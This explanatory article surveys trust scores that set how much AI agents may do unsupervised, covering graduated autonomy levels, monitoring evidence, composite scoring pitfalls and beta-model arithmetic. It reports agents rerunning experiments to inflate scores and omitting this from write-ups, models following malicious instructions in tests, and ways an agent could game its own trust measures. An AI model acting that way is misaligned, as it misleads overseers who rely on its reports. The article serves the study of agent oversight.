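# Trust scores that set how much software agents may do on their own

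## What a trust score is and how it can set an agent's autonomy

A trust score is a number, computed from evidence, that estimates how likely a software agent is to do a task properly. Software agents are programs that act on someone's behalf, for example by answering messages, calling other programs, moving money or changing records. Many now run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may do without asking. They can fix its permissions on the first day, or they can update a trust score while the agent runs, letting it do more unsupervised when the score rises and less when it falls. Researchers have worked on the second approach for language-model agents since 2025.

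Trust scores are useful because approving an agent's actions takes people's time and attention. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant with access to its owner's calendar and email. If the assistant asks for confirmation at every step, it is of little use, but if it never asks, it may cancel a meeting its owner wanted to keep. Approval also adds little safety when the person giving it lacks the context, time or expertise to judge. With a trust score, people can closely review an agent whose record is short or poor and spend less time on one whose record is long and good.

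### The loop

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop, for example, reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and works out how much, if anything, the shop owes. The shop runs the agent at one of four autonomy levels, each a defined set of actions the agent may take without approval.

| Level | What the refund agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Draft a refund, which an employee then carries out |
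| 1 | Issue a refund after an employee approves it |
| 2 | Issue refunds of up to $50 alone, and ask for approval above that |
| 3 | Issue refunds of up to $500 alone, and ask for approval above that |

Suppose the agent starts at level 1. It proposes refunds, an employee accepts or rejects them, and a program computes a trust score from the growing record. When the score passes a threshold that the shop has chosen, the shop's software promotes the agent to level 2. If the score later falls too far, the software demotes the agent to level 1. After the promotion, a $30 refund that used to wait in a queue goes straight to the customer. A person or program observes whether such payments turn out well or badly, and the score changes again.

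The agent's level therefore affects how much the shop learns about it, as well as what it may do on its own. At level 1 an employee reads every proposal, so the shop learns of any mistake the employee can spot. At level 2 small refunds go out unread, and the shop discovers a wrong one only if somebody samples the payments or the accounts fail to balance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists reduced checking as a benefit of trust, since a delegator needs less monitoring and verification when it trusts an agent more. But less checking also means that the shop knows less about the agent just when the agent can do more damage.

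The arithmetic behind a trust score can be simple. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling language-model agents while they run, gives each agent a score *t* between 0 and 1. A normal outcome raises the score to *t* + *r*(1 − *t*), which moves it a fraction *r* of the way towards 1. An anomalous outcome, such as a request that the security gate refuses, lowers it to *t*(1 − *d*). By default, *t* starts at 0.8, *r* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.3. One anomaly lowers the starting score to 0.56. A second lowers it to 0.392, below the first threshold, and the agent loses the right to change anything. A third lowers it to 0.274, below the second threshold, and the system withdraws all the agent's capabilities and confines it to an isolated sandbox.

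Recovery is slow under these settings. At a score of 0.56, a normal outcome adds 0.0044, so an agent needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to make up for a single anomaly. Whether that is too harsh depends on how much harm an anomaly does, which the formula doesn't take into account. The designers tried 23 configurations, changing one setting at a time, and the number of anomalies before sandboxing ranged from 1 to 10. The same conduct can therefore get an agent sandboxed or leave it working, depending on the settings.

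A system can also run the loop without levels. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) set a separate trust threshold for each capability, such as calling a tool or writing to a file. At each step, their program checks the agent, updates its trust values, and issues, keeps or revokes a short-lived permission for each capability. They also split trust into five layers, including whether the agent's statements are reliable and whether it behaves cooperatively. A failure of reliability can lower the other four, because they worry about agents that are agreeable but wrong. A refund agent could follow every procedure politely while misreading the dates on the orders, and a score that counted only good conduct would keep it at level 3.

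### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

The trustor is the person, program or organisation that decides how far to rely on an agent, in this example the shop. The trustee is the agent. Trustworthiness is how the trustee would actually behave. The trustor can only estimate this, and the trust score is that estimate. The score can be too low, for example when a sound agent has handled only ten refunds, or too high, when a faulty agent has handled only easy cases.

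Reputation is an estimate of an agent that many parties share and base on their combined reports. If a dozen shops used the same refund agent and pooled their experience, the resulting estimate would be its reputation. Tomašev and colleagues similarly define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history. They distinguish it from trust, which is private to the delegator and depends on the context. An agent can have an excellent reputation and still fall short of what one cautious shop requires for large payments.

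The paper defines trust somewhat inconsistently, first as a degree of belief that the agent can do the task within the stated constraints and the implied intent, and then as a threshold that the delegator sets. These are separate quantities. The shop might give the refund agent a score of 0.9 and require 0.95 for level 3. Lowering the requirement to 0.85 would promote the agent even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

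A score also applies only to a particular kind of task. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of agents, treats trust as a function of seven inputs: identity, attestation (proof of which software is running), the provenance of the materials used, policy, history, observed behaviour and current context. It evaluates trust afresh for each intended use and rejects a single universal score. For the shop, a long run of correct refunds is therefore weak evidence that the same agent can be trusted to change prices.

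### Autonomy is separate from capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The essay argues that developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy level without changing its model or tools, and that a high level doesn't mean the agent is clever. It sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user.

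| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work, with the agent helping on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
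| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

The essay illustrates all five levels with a user who asks an agent for a report on generative AI. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. At level 1, the user searches and reads while the agent suggests queries. At level 5, the agent delivers the finished report. A highly capable agent can be at a low level if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a weak agent can be at a high level if it only does arithmetic in the background.

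The refund agent's levels do not correspond one-to-one with these. At level 0 the employee pays out the money, at level 1 the employee approves payments, and at level 2 the employee leaves small ones to the agent. Level 3 keeps the employee's role the same as at level 2 but raises the amount of money at stake. Moving up a level does not make the agent better at judging refunds.

The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which shrinks when an agent has fewer tools. A falling trust score can reduce either one. The shop reduces its agent's autonomy when it goes back to having an employee approve every refund, while *AGENTCAP* reduces an agent's agency by withdrawing its write access, because no employee's approval would let the agent use a tool it no longer has.

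The essay proposes an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. New tools or a new environment would require a renewal. The certificate would set a ceiling that no trust score can lift. The refund agent has a ceiling too, since a refund above $500 needs an employee's approval however good the agent's record is. Mirsky and colleagues make the more general point that an agent should still respect the limits its user has chosen as it gains autonomy.

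### Where the idea comes from

Computational trust and adjustable autonomy both date from the 1990s. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, expressed trust in mathematics simple enough to build into an artificial agent, which could then decide which other agents to rely on. This work started computational trust as a field. Adjustable autonomy developed separately, partly in space engineering. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, defined it as a system's ability to switch among many levels of autonomy while it operates. Many systems of the time offered only manual and automatic modes. A radio signal can take 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, which is too long for steering a rover from Earth on lengthy missions, but no rover expected at the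 time could explore alone for ten days, find interesting samples and return safely. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, presented at a symposium on the subject, called for a theory connecting delegation and trust to levels of autonomy. Two years later, in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, they examined when a change in what a user delegates also expands or restricts the agent's autonomy.

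Starting in 2025, research on language-model agents brought the two lines of work together again. In December of that year, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argued in *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, that an agent's permissions should change with its trustworthiness. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues described what they call graduated authority, in which agents with little trust work under transaction caps and mandatory oversight, and agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. By November 2026, some designs had explicit formulas and thresholds, including *AGENTCAP* and *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), which studies a policy called TRAP for moving a running agent between graded levels of authority. Much of this work draws on earlier research. Nipu and colleagues compute each trust value with the beta model, a standard formula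 from reputation systems that turns successes and failures into an estimate. Mirsky and colleagues point out that deciding when an agent should act, ask, wait or hand back control is an established problem in adjustable autonomy.

### Fixed permissions and identity checks

Unlike a trust score, most computer security checks who is making a request. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who issues an unforgeable credential naming one agent. The credential lets the agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, then expires. Anyone can establish which agent is trading and who is responsible for it. But the credential sets no conditions on how well the agent trades, so an agent that lost money on every trade would still meet its terms.

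Shi and colleagues see this gap as the central weakness of agent security. A conventional system checks a program's permissions once, when the program identifies itself, on the assumption that the program will keep doing what its developers wrote it to do. But a language-model agent's behaviour depends on what it reads. An agent with permission to read email can use that same permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links.

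The paper supports the argument with a proof that no procedure can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt something outside its permissions. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. The proof is less damaging to fixed permissions than the paper suggests, because a fixed limit does not need prediction. Software that blocks every unapproved refund above $500 does so whatever the agent was about to try. A trust score cannot predict perfectly either. The email example is the better argument, because it concerns actions inside the limit, where a fixed rule treats good and bad uses alike.

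Some security systems check each request as it arrives instead of checking only once, an approach known as zero trust. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* presents its policy, TRAP, as a complement to these systems. Access control determines whether a request is allowed, while TRAP determines how much authority a running agent has. In the shop example, access control would determine whether the agent may call the payment service at all, and the trust rule whether it may send $50 or $500 without involving an employee.

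Shi and colleagues propose a system that divides its current trust in an agent by the risk of the action the agent proposes. The agent acts alone if the ratio is above an upper threshold, the system asks the user if it is between the upper and lower thresholds, and the system blocks the action if it is below the lower one. At the same level of trust, a $20 refund might go through while a $400 refund waits for an employee's approval. The system bases trust on the agent's current inputs and plan, so trust can fall during a task, for instance when a customer's message contains hidden instructions to the agent. A score based only on past outcomes would fall only after the attack had caused a wrong payment and somebody had noticed it.

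## What is observed and counted as evidence

The refund agent's score depends on what the shop records about it. The shop could check whether each refund was correct, follow the steps the agent took, count broken rules, note how often employees overrule the agent, ask the agent how sure it is, or collect signed statements about it from other systems. These kinds of evidence differ in cost, and each misses some mistakes.

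Tomašev and colleagues sort the ways of monitoring a delegated task along five axes.

| Axis | Lighter option | More demanding option |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Check the final result | Follow the intermediate steps |
| Observability | Infer progress from changes in files or databases | Get status reports from the agent as it works |
| Transparency | See only what goes in and what comes out | Inspect the agent's reasoning and memory |
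| Privacy | The agent reveals its data | The agent proves that it computed correctly without revealing the data |
| Topology | Monitor only the agent that received the task | Rely on signed reports about the agents to which it passed parts of the task |

### Outcomes, steps and rule violations

Final outcomes, such as whether a refund was correct, are the evidence closest to what the shop wants. They are easy to collect when a program can check them, as software tests check code. Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting a large task until every piece can be checked this way. Some work is hard to split like this. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that evaluations of AI research agents have been limited to narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. A trust score can have the same bias, because an agent's record grows fastest on the work that is easiest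 to check.

An agent can also reach the right outcome for a bad reason. Suppose 95% of small refund claims are honest. An agent that approves every claim without opening the order will be right 95% of the time, but it will keep paying false claims from anyone who discovers that it doesn't check.

A record of steps would expose this agent at once, since it would contain no order lookups. Steps take more storage and more time to review than outcomes, but Tomašev and colleagues consider them essential for long or critical tasks. Scoring steps can also penalize an agent for harmless variation. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) presents a test framework that scores ten aspects of an agent's recorded run, including its plan, its choice of tools and whether its answer matches what the tools returned. The score for execution integrity falls if an agent needlessly checks the weather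 before looking up a flight, even if its answer is right. Under tool selection, a weather check before a booking counts as reasonable.

Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what happens inside it, so the shop should give any written reasoning in the record less weight than the agent's actions.

Rule violations are the easiest evidence to collect, because the software that blocks a forbidden action can log it at the same moment. They don't show mistakes the rules allow, such as a $40 refund to the wrong customer. An agent can also have a clean record because it is incompetent. Nag and colleagues separate agents that recognise a malicious request and refuse it from agents that avoid harm only because they fail to understand the task. In five of their nine tests, the model Llama 3.3 70B avoided harm only because it failed to understand the task. Sarvam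 105B understood the malicious instruction and carried it out in four tests. Llama would do better on a count of violations, but its record gives little reason to expect that a more capable version would refuse.

### Corrections, self-reports and attestations

An employee who rejects an agent's proposed refund judges the agent's decision before any money moves, and often gives a reason. Reviewing refunds takes up the employee's time and catches only the mistakes the employee can recognise. Approvals are weaker evidence than rejections, because a busy employee may approve a refund without reading it.

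An agent's stated confidence is easy to collect, but it becomes evidence only when somebody compares it with results. If the agent says it is 90% sure about each of 100 refunds, about 90 should turn out to be correct. Tomašev and colleagues cite a series of studies in which AI models were overconfident even when wrong.

Longer self-reports are no more reliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a method for training AI models. The target was a method that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip used for such training. The agent running on Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. The one running on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the evaluators adjusted for its slower training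 and excluded gains from rerunning experiments.

The agents Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical experiments, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its final write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the results, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

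The agents' write-ups described their methods in detail but omitted that the methods did little, already existed, or both. Owen and Bye do not call these accounts directly untrue. A trust score based on the write-ups would have recorded two successes. The evaluators discovered the omissions by checking the results and reading the transcripts, which offsets part of the saving from delegating the research.

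Attestations are statements that their author signs cryptographically. They matter when an agent passes work on. Suppose the refund agent hires a fraud-checking agent, which hires another agent to read photographs of damaged goods. The shop has no contract with the photograph reader and may be unable to observe it. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the fraud checker monitors the photograph reader and signs a report with, for example, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. The signature proves who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the score is only as reliable as the fraud checker's monitoring. The scheme therefore has a third party certify how the fraud checker monitors other agents.

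Mathematical proofs can replace some of these reports. A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent show that it ran a computation correctly on private data without revealing the data. The shop could use one to confirm that an agent had applied the refund formula correctly to a customer's order, but not that the goods were damaged.

### Five measures from a log the agent cannot edit

The most detailed proposal for turning such records into measures is *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft defines five properties of an agent, each with a score from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 by default.

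| Property | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The agent states high confidence in actions that the rules then permit |
| Judgment | The agent asks for help, and a person's response suggests that it was right to ask |
| Effectiveness | The agent's sessions end with the declared goal achieved |
| Precision | The agent rarely has to undo its own actions |
| Adaptability | After a refusal, the agent revises its request and succeeds in the same session |

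A separate program enforces the rules, records every action and signs each entry in a log that nobody can change afterwards. Only these entries count towards the scores, so an agent cannot raise its score by describing its work favourably.

The agent still supplies some of the log's contents, including its confidence figures and its requests for help. Sato considers two ways to exploit this. An agent could state low confidence in actions it expects the program to refuse, but that counts as neutral, so the agent gains nothing. It could also try to collect credit by asking people about trivial matters, but it loses a little credit if a person approves such a request too quickly (in under 30 seconds by default). Sessions that an operator cuts short also count, so an agent cannot erase a bad session by getting itself shut down.

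These defences protect the log from tampering, but the measures can still miss what matters to the shop. Self-assessment compares the agent's confidence with whether the rules permitted an action. At level 3, the rules would permit a $400 refund to the wrong customer, so an agent that made this mistake with 95% confidence would gain credit for knowing its own limits. The 30-second limit is also ambiguous, because a quick approval may mean that the question was trivial or that the employee didn't read it.

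Precision is calculated as 1 − *c*/0.05, with a minimum of 0, where *c* is the share of actions that the agent later reversed. This creates a worse problem, because an agent that notices a wrong payment and reverses it loses points, while one that leaves the payment alone keeps a perfect score. The formula is also stricter than Sato's own worked example, which lists a score of 0.90 for one reversal in 47 actions. That is a rate of 2.1%, for which the formula gives 0.57.

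Some scores are also based on very few events. Sato treats the combined score as unreliable until at least 20 sessions contribute to each measure. In the worked example, an agent meets this minimum after 30 sessions and has a judgment score of 0.88, although it asked for help only three or four times.

### How a combined score can hide a fatal weakness

Five or ten scores are hard to compare across many agents, so most designs combine them into one composite score. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which each score is multiplied by a weight and the weights add up to 1. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025), which describes a security architecture for networks of agents, combines four scores this way: how closely recent actions match expected ones, what other agents report, past performance, and compliance with policies and regulations.

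The weights have no stated values, and the composite score depends heavily on them. An agent that ignores every policy scores 0 on compliance but could have perfect scores on everything else. With four equal weights, its composite score would be 0.75. If compliance had a weight of only 0.1, the score would be 0.9, which looks excellent.

In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) score the software tools, often from another company, that AI agents use to run mobile networks. Each tool starts with a perfect score of 100 and can lose points for five reasons: its recommendations drift from an approved baseline, it touches equipment outside its permitted scope, network performance falls after its changes, its recommendations are inconsistent, or the system detects an anomaly. Each penalty runs from 0 to 100, and its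 weight determines how many points the tool loses.

In the paper's example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty update, and its recommendations drift by 60% of the maximum that the operator allows. Drift has a weight of 0.3, so this lowers the trust score by 18 points, from 100 to 82. A fall in network performance then lowers it by 10 points (0.25 × 40), and a small anomaly lowers it by another 3 (0.2 × 15). The score is now 69, below the threshold of 70, so the operator's system starts to monitor the tool more closely.

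An operator can easily see how many points each problem took off. But the score is still a weighted sum and can hide a serious fault in the same way. The largest default weight is 0.3, so the maximum penalty of any one kind leaves a tool that had a perfect score at 70, which is not below the threshold. Sharma and colleagues intended this, so that no single event would make a tool skip a stage of restriction. They mention 15 points as a possible penalty for touching equipment outside the permitted scope. A tool with a perfect score that did so would keep 85 points and its full privileges unless other penalties followed.

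In *AgentAudit*, Nag and colleagues limit an agent's weighted total to 30 if it scores 29.9 or less on security, execution integrity, or tool faithfulness, which measures whether its answer reflects what its tools returned. They added this cap because security has a weight of only 0.08. Without the cap, an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on the other nine measures would total 92.

The cap covers three of the ten measures. Alignment, which here means the quality of the model's reasoning about harmful requests, is not one of them, so an agent that scores 0 on alignment and 100 on everything else gets a total of 90. The cap also makes the total drop sharply at the threshold. With 100 on the other nine measures, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, and a score of 29.9 gives 30. Nag and colleagues ran each test only once and used a language model as the judge, so chance could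 determine whether the cap applies to an agent that scores near 30.

Averaging over tasks can undo the cap's effect. GPT-5 was capped at 30 in two of the nine tests, one of them a jailbreak, in which a user tries to persuade the model to break its safety rules. It scored between 90 and 99 in the other seven, so its overall average was 80.6. Someone who saw only the average would not know that the agent had understood a malicious instruction and followed it.

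Sato forbids using the composite score alone for any automatic change in an agent's authority. The system can recommend that a person give an agent more authority only if each of the five scores reaches its own threshold, so a strong score on one property cannot make up for a weak score on another.

### When the failure is not the agent's fault

A refund may go to the wrong customer because the agent misread the order or because the order database was wrong. Nag and colleagues try to separate such cases by comparing each stage of a run with the correct answer. In one example, a flight costs ₹5,000, but an attacker has altered the booking tool to return ₹8,000. If the agent reports ₹8,000, it has relayed the output faithfully and the tool is at fault. In another, the tool returns $5,000 and the agent reports $1,000, so the error is the agent's. The comparison works because the test designers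 stored the true fare where the agent could not see it, but a shop rarely has a separate record of the correct details of its customers' orders.

Even designed tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of programming ability, were broken. If trust scores started from results on that test, some agents would lose points because of faults in the test.

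One cause can also produce several bad signals. Sharma and colleagues count only the largest penalty when several follow the same action within 60 seconds and concern the same equipment. In the antenna example, they count the drift and the fall in performance separately. If the two had met the rule for a shared cause, the tool would have lost 18 points for them instead of 28, and its final score would have stayed above the threshold, at 79. The choice of a 60-second window can therefore determine whether the operator starts watching the tool more closely.

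Sato recommends letting people mark a reversed action as the result of outside events, such as bad weather, so that the reversal does not lower the precision score. This is fairer to the agent, but it gives an operator who wants to keep the agent working an easy way to excuse its mistakes. Elsewhere in the draft, an agent that urgently asks for help receives a strongly negative mark for judgment if nobody answers in time, even though it was right to ask and other people failed to respond.

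Tomašev and colleagues consider an agent that faithfully carries out a person's malicious instructions and loses reputation for it. They want agents to question or refuse such requests, and audits to distinguish an agent's poor execution from harmful instructions. That distinction is hard to make if the log records what the agent did but not who instructed it.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

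The shop may learn of a wrong refund weeks after the payment, and it may learn of some errors much more often than others. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer has a reason to complain, but a customer who received $40 too much has little reason to mention it. If complaints are the main evidence, an overgenerous agent will look better than a strict one that makes the same number of errors.

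Until the shop knows whether a refund was correct, it can count the refund as a success or leave it out of the error rate. Suppose the agent has made 200 refunds, and the shop knows the results of 100, of which 4 were wrong. Counting the other 100 as successes gives an error rate of 2%. Leaving them out gives 4%, which is the better estimate if the unknown results resemble the known ones. A penalty score falls only when somebody detects a problem, so refunds with unknown results count as successes by default.

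To deal with mistakes discovered late, Sharma and colleagues' system lists every change a tool made in the 72 hours before it lost trust and traces which services those changes affected. In the antenna example, the system finds 847 changes across 12 radio cells and connects them to three network slices, which are virtual networks that share the same equipment. The operator can then undo the most damaging changes first. The default of 72 hours suits a network that measures performance every few seconds, but a shop that learns of its mistakes from monthly accounts would need a much longer period.

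### Supervision changes the evidence

The lighter checking that follows a promotion can also distort the trust score. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 small claims at each level and gets 50 of them, or 5%, wrong each time. At level 1 the employee catches 40 of the errors. At level 2 the shop thoroughly checks a random 100 of the payments and finds 5 errors. If the shop divides the errors it found by all 1,000 claims, the agent's error rate seems to fall from 4% to 0.5%, even though the agent is no more reliable than before. Dividing the level 2 errors by the 100 payments checked gives the correct rate of 5%.

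| Level | What the shop counts | Errors counted | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds the employee rejected | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 | Wrong refunds that were paid, if all come to light | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | Errors found in the sample, with unchecked payments counted as correct | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 | Errors found in the sample, with unchecked payments left out | 5 of 100 | 5% |

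If the shop counts only wrong payments at level 1, it credits the agent with the employee's work and may promote the agent too early. If the shop then treats unchecked payments as correct, the error rate appears to fall from 1% to 0.5% after the promotion, although five times as many wrong refunds reach customers.

Close supervision can also prevent an agent from showing the judgment the shop wants to measure. Sato's judgment score counts requests for help only when the agent chooses to make them, not when the rules require them. An agent that must ask about every refund therefore produces no evidence of whether it would know when to ask, which the shop needs to know before promoting it to level 2.

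The shop can avoid the errors in the table by changing what it counts. At level 1, it can count the agent's original proposals, including those the employee corrected. At level 2, it can check a random sample of payments and count only those. The shop then still has to do some of the checking that the promotion was supposed to save, and its evidence is less precise. If the true error rate is 5%, a random sample of 100 payments will usually contain 1 to 9 wrong ones, so a single sample cannot reliably distinguish this agent from one with half the error rate.

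## Computing trust from an agent's own record

Once the shop has checked a sample of refunds, it needs a formula that turns the counts of correct and wrong ones into a score. The obvious choice is the share that were correct. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a design for agents that write to a common memory, starts from that share and gives an agent with no record a neutral 0.5. One correct answer then raises the agent's score from 0.5 to 1, and one wrong answer lowers it to 0, which is too large a change for such a short record.

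### The beta model

The usual remedy is the beta model, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002) for rating traders in online markets. It assumes that the agent gets each refund right with a fixed probability *p*, unknown to the shop, and that the outcomes are independent. The score follows in four steps.

1. Before any outcomes arrive, the shop treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
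2. For any given *p*, the probability of a particular sequence of *r* good and *s* bad outcomes is *p*^*r*(1 − *p*)^*s*.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting belief by this probability and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. The result is a curve known as the beta distribution, with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. It is high over values of *p* that fit the record and low over values that don't.
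4. The trust score is the mean of this curve, (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), which is also the probability that the next outcome will be good.

With 7 good outcomes and 1 bad one, the score is 8/10, or 0.8. This is the mean of the curve for *p*, which is lower than the peak at 7/8, or 0.875, because the curve has a longer tail towards 0 than towards 1. Jøsang and Ismail call the score the most likely value of *p*, but the most likely value is at the peak.

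The formula works as if every agent began with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and one correct refund raises its score to 2/3 instead of 1. The imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate. After 95 correct refunds out of 100, the score is 0.941, close to the actual success rate of 0.95.

The counts can be fractions. A refund that went to the right customer but was slightly too large could add 0.5 to each count. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving valuable transactions more weight, so that a trader cannot build a high rating on trivial sales. Suppose the refund agent has issued 50 correct refunds of $20 and one wrong refund of $400. If all refunds count equally, it scores 51/53, or 0.96. If the $400 refund counts 20 times as much as a $20 one, the score is 51/72, or 0.71. The lower score better reflects the money at risk, but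 it treats one observed mistake as 20.

### How certain a score is

An agent that got 8 of 8 refunds right scores 0.90, and an agent that got 88 of 96 right scores 0.91, but the shop knows far more about the second agent. The second agent's true success rate is probably between 0.84 and 0.96. The first agent's could plausibly be 0.80, because 8 correct refunds in a row would not be unusual at that rate.

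Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, report certainty as a second number beside the score. They calculate it from the beta curve, which is a flat line at height 1 when there is no evidence. As evidence arrives, the curve rises above that line in some places and falls below it in others. Certainty is the area between the curve and the line where the curve is higher, or ½∫|*f*(*x*) − 1|d*x*, where *f* is the height of the curve and *x* runs from 0 to 1. The integral is halved because it counts the areas both above and below the line, which are always equal.

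This measure rises with the amount of evidence and falls when the evidence conflicts. An older measure by Jøsang, (*r* + *s*)/(*r* + *s* + 2), depends only on the amount of evidence. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate, shown in the last column of the table, is another way to allow for a short record.

| Record | Beta score | Certainty (Wang and colleagues) | Certainty (Jøsang) | Lower end of 95% interval |
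|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 correct | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 8 of 8 correct | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 88 of 96 correct | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The lower end is easier to use than a separate certainty figure because the shop can compare it directly with a threshold. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* makes this comparison for high-stakes decisions, using a standard formula called the Wilson interval. If the shop required 0.85, the agent with 8 correct refunds would pass on its beta score of 0.90 but fail on its lower end of 0.68. It would need 22 correct refunds in a row to pass on the lower end.

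A shop can also hold off on a decision until it has more evidence. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, allows a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In its example, an agent has 50 trials and must show a success rate of at least 0.85. The lower end of its confidence interval is 0.789, so the verdict is inconclusive. By the Wilson formula, an agent would have to succeed in at least 48 of the 50 trials to pass. A promotion rule based on the beta score alone would often promote or refuse such an agent because of one or two outcomes.

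### The forgetting factor and its cap

The beta model gives a refund from last year the same weight as one from this morning. If the agent has changed since then, the old outcomes describe an agent that no longer exists. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, a number λ between 0 and 1. Each time an outcome arrives, the program multiplies both counts by λ and then adds the new outcome:

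*r* ← λ*r* + 1 and *s* ← λ*s* after a good outcome

*r* ← λ*r* and *s* ← λ*s* + 1 after a bad outcome

The program only has to store the two counts. With λ = 0.95, the latest outcome counts as 1, the one before it as 0.95, the one before that as 0.9025, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − λ), which is 20, however long the record grows. An agent with only good outcomes therefore has a weighted count of at most 20, and its score can never exceed 21/22, or about 0.955.

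| Forgetting factor | Most outcomes the record can count for | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.750 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.857 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.955 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Jøsang and Ismail noticed that the factor determines the highest rating an agent can get. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies their model, including the cap, to language-model agents that negotiate with one another. A language model counts the good and bad events in each public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score. The score always stays between 1/12 and 11/12, the limits for a record that never counts for more than 10 outcomes.

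A designer who chooses the forgetting factor and the promotion threshold separately can easily make promotion impossible. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agents that handle sensitive information, uses a beta score and gives 0.98 as an example of a promotion threshold. Without forgetting, an agent would pass 0.98 after 49 good outcomes in a row. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, no number of good outcomes would be enough. The factor has to be above about 0.979 for any agent to pass the threshold.

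A threshold just below the cap can make an agent keep moving up and down between levels although its reliability never changes. Suppose the shop uses a factor of 0.95 and requires a score of 0.95 for level 3. A new agent reaches that score after 45 correct refunds in a row. A single mistake then lowers the score to about 0.90, and the agent needs another 47 correct refunds in a row to recover. An agent that is right 98% of the time makes a mistake about once in 50 refunds, so it would qualify for level 3 at most 40% of the time.

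Forgetting also limits how certain a score can be. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) prove that the effective amount of evidence has an upper bound that depends only on the forgetting factor. At a factor of 0.9, they say a score can be at most as certain as a plain beta score after eight outcomes, though their own formula gives ten. Either way, even 10,000 correct refunds can't make an agent's score more certain than that.

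Discounting older outcomes can leave a score resting on so little evidence that the order of the outcomes matters a great deal. *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent with 8 good outcomes out of 10. The plain beta score is 0.75 in any order. When each outcome's weight is multiplied by 0.8 every time a newer one arrives, the score is 0.799 if the two failures came first and 0.567 if they came last.

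Some systems discount old evidence as time passes rather than as new outcomes arrive. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* moves each score halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days, so an idle agent with a score of 0.9 would fall to 0.7 after 30 days and 0.6 after 60. This makes sense if the agent's surroundings change while it is idle, but otherwise it discards good evidence.

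### When forgetting helps and when it misleads

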